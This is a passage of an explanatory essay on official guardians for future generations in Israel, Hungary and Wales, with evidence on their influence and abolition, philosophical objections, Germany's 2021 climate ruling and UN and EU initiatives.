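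Parliament had to send the commissioner every bill. If he thought one particularly relevant to future generations, the committee responsible had to invite him and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. The full parliament then received a summary of his opinion with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies, although a minister could withhold any that would endanger security, foreign relations or public safety.

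The right to reasonable time was in effect a power to delay bills, which matters most when a government is in a hurry. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge and the only person to hold the post, seldom used it. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes his explanation that a commissioner who delays bills "risks drawing antagonism from all sides". When he did use it, he did so informally and behind the scenes.

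His former deputy, Nira Lamay Rachlevsky, credits the office with the opening section of Israel's coastline law, which makes the coast the property of the public and of future generations. She said this in an interview for Kopča's undergraduate thesis, *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (2024), which relies on one senior official from each of the Israeli and Welsh offices, neither of whom was a neutral witness.

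When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the speaker appointed nobody to replace him. Naama Teschner, a parliamentary researcher, later attributed the commission's abolition to its cost and to a feeling among members of parliament that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Rachlevsky called the cost an excuse, which is plausible because the office had only four staff. She wondered whether the commission would have survived if Shoham had spoken less to the press.

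One member of parliament complained that the commission went beyond supplying facts and was "determining morally what is good and what is bad". But a guardian can hardly avoid moral judgments. Unlike a researcher, a guardian who tells parliament that a bill will deprive people living in 2060 of a clean coastline must also have a view on whether that matters.

### Hungary's ombudsman becomes a deputy

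Hungarian members of parliament had been proposing an ombudsman for future generations since 2001. Parliament agreed to create one in late 2007, by an almost unanimous vote according to the Hungarian Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009*. According to slides published by the OECD, three votes to fill the post failed before parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, a lawyer, in 2008.

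By Rose's count, the office had 19 of the 21 features that can give a guardian influence, more than any other he studied. It gave advice, handled complaints and started legal proceedings. But Converge, a European research project, judged that the office had little influence on legislation. The number of complaints an ombudsman handles is a poor guide to how many decisions changed as a result.

In 2010 a right-wing party in Hungary won enough seats to rewrite the constitution by itself. From January 2012 the ombudsman for future generations became a deputy to the general human rights commissioner, with a staff of four. According to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, from the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, the deputy can still start or join investigations, propose that a law go to the Constitutional Court, and initiate intervention in environmental court cases. But the deputy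 depends on the commissioner for staff, money and access to the government.

In October 2012 parliament elected Marcel Szabó to a six-year term as Fülöp's successor, but he left in 2016 to become a judge on the Constitutional Court. Parliament also elects those judges, so a deputy who hopes for promotion is in a similar position to an Anthropic trustee who hopes for a job at the company. Nothing suggests that the prospect of promotion affected Szabó's work.

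### The Welsh commissioner and the M4

The Welsh Act gives public bodies, from the government down to local councils, a legal duty to work towards seven long-term goals. The commissioner advises them and monitors their progress. Under section 20, the commissioner can also review a public body and make recommendations, and the body must publish a reply explaining why it rejects any of them. Someone closely involved with the office told Averchenkova and colleagues that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening". The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, used the review power twice in seven years.

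Her best-known success was against a plan to spend £1.4 billion on 22.5 kilometres of motorway to relieve the M4 around Newport. Howe argued that the road was incompatible with the Act on environmental, financial and equity grounds, and that the money should go to public transport because a quarter of Welsh families had no car. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road in 2019 and said publicly that the Act was instrumental in the decision. He also cited the cost, so he might have cancelled it without the Act. Howe had been active in the Labour Party, so her opposition to a Labour government's road is some evidence that she acted independently.

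Even a small influence on such a decision could justify the office's budget. If Howe raised the chance of cancellation by one percentage point, she saved an expected £14 million, or nearly eight years of the office's peak budget. This assumes the road was not worth building, and drivers who face congestion near Newport may disagree.

The office's own figures on its wider influence are mixed. According to those figures, as reported by Kopča, the government had carried out 59% of the recommendations in the commissioner's 2020 report. It had carried out 93% of those on cutting carbon emissions, which it was already committed to doing, and 24% of those on adverse childhood experiences. In 2024 the office's budget was cut by 5% and, at the same time, it lost a fifth of its staff.

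Marie Brousseau-Navarro, then deputy commissioner, told Kopča that the lack of enforcement powers is useful because officials who do not fear a penalty speak more honestly about their problems. But Mick Antoniw, a former Labour minister, warned a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer. He also suggested that the commissioner has few, if any, powers to hold public bodies to account.

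The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee published the latest official review, *Fit for the Future?*, in March 2026. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter*, the cross-party report endorsed involving communities across the country in what happens next. Several people Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed want bigger changes, such as letting the commissioner start legal challenges and having parliament rather than the government appoint the commissioner.

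### Do strong guardians get abolished?

Three cases are too few to show that politicians cut back guardians who can obstruct them and tolerate those who only advise. Even if an office's power had no effect on its survival, and exactly one of the three was going to survive, there would be a one-in-three chance that it would be the weakest.

Rose tested the idea on eight guardians. He called a guardian strong if it was based on an act of parliament and had at least one power that politicians could not simply ignore.

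| | Still active | Dismantled |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Wales | Israel, Hungary's ombudsman |
| Weak | Canada, Malta, Hungary's deputy | Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations |

Two of the three strong guardians have closed, compared with two of the five weak ones. If four of the eight had closed at random, there would have been a 50% chance of losing at least two strong ones. The Welsh office also counts as strong here because public bodies have to respond to its recommendations, although most people would call it advisory.

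Having little power did not protect guardians either. The president of the French council resigned over nuclear tests, and the government never filled the council's posts again. The British commission closed amid budget cuts. Rose concludes that guardians last longest when they have moderate powers, a firm legal basis and some mutual dependence with politicians. He may well be right, but he drew that conclusion from these eight cases, so they cannot also be used to test it.

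Hungary's reform also turned the separate ombudsman for national minorities into a deputy, so another possible explanation is that parliament wanted fewer independent watchdogs in general.

All four closures happened close to a change of government. Labour led every Welsh government from the creation of the commissioner's post until the election of May 2026, so the office had never faced that risk. In *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales expects the new government to set new well-being objectives and publish a report on future trends. Brousseau-Navarro was reassured that only a new law could abolish the office. But Israel's speaker stopped the commission's work without changing the law, by leaving the post empty.

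Kopča cites a comparison by Moritz von Knebel that gave Wales 4.1 out of 5, the best score of nine institutions, and Israel 1.5. These scores need careful interpretation, since longevity was one of the seven qualities he rated and the Israeli office scored badly partly because parliament had abolished it.

### Can anyone represent the unborn?

The main democratic argument for guardians is the all-affected principle, which holds that a decision should take account of the interests of everyone it affects. Today's decisions affect future people, who have no vote. In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed that environmentalists should elect some members of parliament to represent future people. In 2005 the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli suggested another way to fill such seats.

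*Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), an essay collection edited by Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, examines many such designs. In one essay, which Rose summarises, Michael MacKenzie gives four causes of short-sighted politics. Voters prefer benefits that come soon, politicians need results before the next election, interest groups press for quick returns, and future people have no voice. A guardian directly addresses only the last cause, and the other three explain why politicians might ignore or abolish the guardian.

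Israel and Hungary created strong guardians for future generations in years of slow growth and high unemployment, although some philosophers have argued that short-sighted politicians would not do so.

Future generations cannot authorise or correct a guardian appointed to act for them. *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024) argues that an office can still count as their representative if a parliament or government recognises it as one and gives it access to decisions. This explains how such an office can exist, but it does not establish that the office represents them correctly. It also means that the guardian's authority comes from living politicians, who can take it back.

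One objection to these guardians is that nobody knows what future people will want. Defenders reply that future people will certainly need clean air, water and food. That is enough reason to object to poisoning a river, but it gives much less help with choosing between a motorway and better buses, since people in 2090 might have welcomed either. *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations* (Rose, 2016) argues that we will affect future people whatever we do, so we could never leave them entirely free to decide for themselves. It recommends "reflective paternalism", which means accepting that we decide for them and doing so thoughtfully.

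**Present choices partly determine who will exist.** The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A new motorway changes where people live and whom they meet, and a couple who conceive a month later have a different child. After a century, much of the population might be people who would not have been born without the road. If their lives are worth living, none of them can say the road left them worse off, even if it polluted their town.

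One reply is that a guardian does not have to represent particular individuals. Whoever lives in Newport in 2120 will need clean air, and it would be worse if they had asthma than if different people lived there in good health. Many philosophers accept this comparison when the number of people is the same either way. It is harder to know what a guardian should say about a policy that also changes how many people there will be.

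**An unelected office may override living voters.** Israeli politicians made this objection, which is strongest against a veto. It is weaker if the guardian can only delay parliament's decision or require a public body to explain its own, because parliament or the public body still has the final say. Averchenkova and colleagues favour rules that make governments consider advice at critical stages and publish their reasons for rejecting it. Some scholars also propose that randomly chosen citizens discuss the guardian's work, so that its view of the future doesn't come only from one official and a few staff.

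Living voters may also want a guardian. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a six-country survey in which support for such institutions exceeded 75%. But support is easier to express in a survey than after a guardian has opposed something the respondent wants, such as a new road. In the experiment with Japanese students, the group member who spoke for later people could only argue, and so could not override anyone.

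### Germany protects people already alive

A court can protect the future without anyone claiming to represent people not yet born. In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints about the country's climate law, several of them from young people. It found the law incompatible with fundamental rights because the law did not specify in enough detail how emissions would fall from 2031 onwards, but it rejected the rest of the complaints (Federal Constitutional Court, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021).

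Suppose a country can emit only ten more units of carbon and its law allows nine of them by 2030. People would then have to manage on one unit for the following decades. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so the state would have to restrict travel, heating and work severely. The court treated the generous allowance before 2030 as already endangering people's freedom after 2030. Verfassungsblog calls the resulting protection a right to "intertemporal freedom", which people can invoke against the later effects of the state's failure to act now.

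The complainants did not need a guardian, because they existed and could sue for themselves. They knew what they wanted, and the non-identity problem did not arise. According to the headnotes of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the state's duty to protect life and health can also include an "objective duty to protect future generations". In German law, an objective duty binds the state without giving any particular person the right to enforce it.

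Within months of the ruling, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65%. No guardian in the three countries had the court's authority, and a government cannot easily leave a constitutional court empty because it dislikes one judgment. But the protection lasts only as long as the complainants live. A child born in 2015 might live until 2100, so people born in 2090 would benefit from that child's rights for about a decade. After that, they would need the objective duty and somebody willing to enforce it.

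### The United Nations and the European Union

In September 2024, United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. The secretary-general had proposed a special envoy to promote it, but the members agreed only to "take note" of the idea. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)* lists the envoy's terms of reference and budget proposals as complete. Tilbury (2026) reports in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that the post was still empty in August 2026, and points out that agreeing on a principle is often easier than changing institutions to deliver it. The secretary-general's office has also been planning a network of staff across UN bodies to encourage long-term thinking.

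The envoy would help governments apply the declaration but would have no power over them. The School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, which calls for the appointment, says philanthropic donors would pay for the post. That would spare the UN the expense when it is short of money, but it would give the envoy a reason to please the donors as well as the secretary-general.

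Glenn Micallef has been the European commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport since 2024. He is a member of the EU's executive, so he has more direct access to decisions than the Welsh commissioner but is not independent of the people making them. He also has to speak for the young and for sport. People who know the Welsh office told Averchenkova and colleagues that it benefits from having no group to look after other than future generations.

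In March 2026 the European Commission adopted Micallef's strategy on intergenerational fairness. Creatives Unite's *From Boomers to Zoomers* (2026) lists the strategy's main measures as an index of how well countries protect future generations, training materials for public administrations and a forum on demography. The Commission promises a progress report in early 2028 (European Commission, *Commission presents first-ever strategy on intergenerational fairness*, 2026). The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (2026) notes that the strategy is a Communication, a policy document with no binding force. A government that scores badly on the index may therefore be embarrassed, but unlike a Welsh council, it will not have to explain itself in writing.
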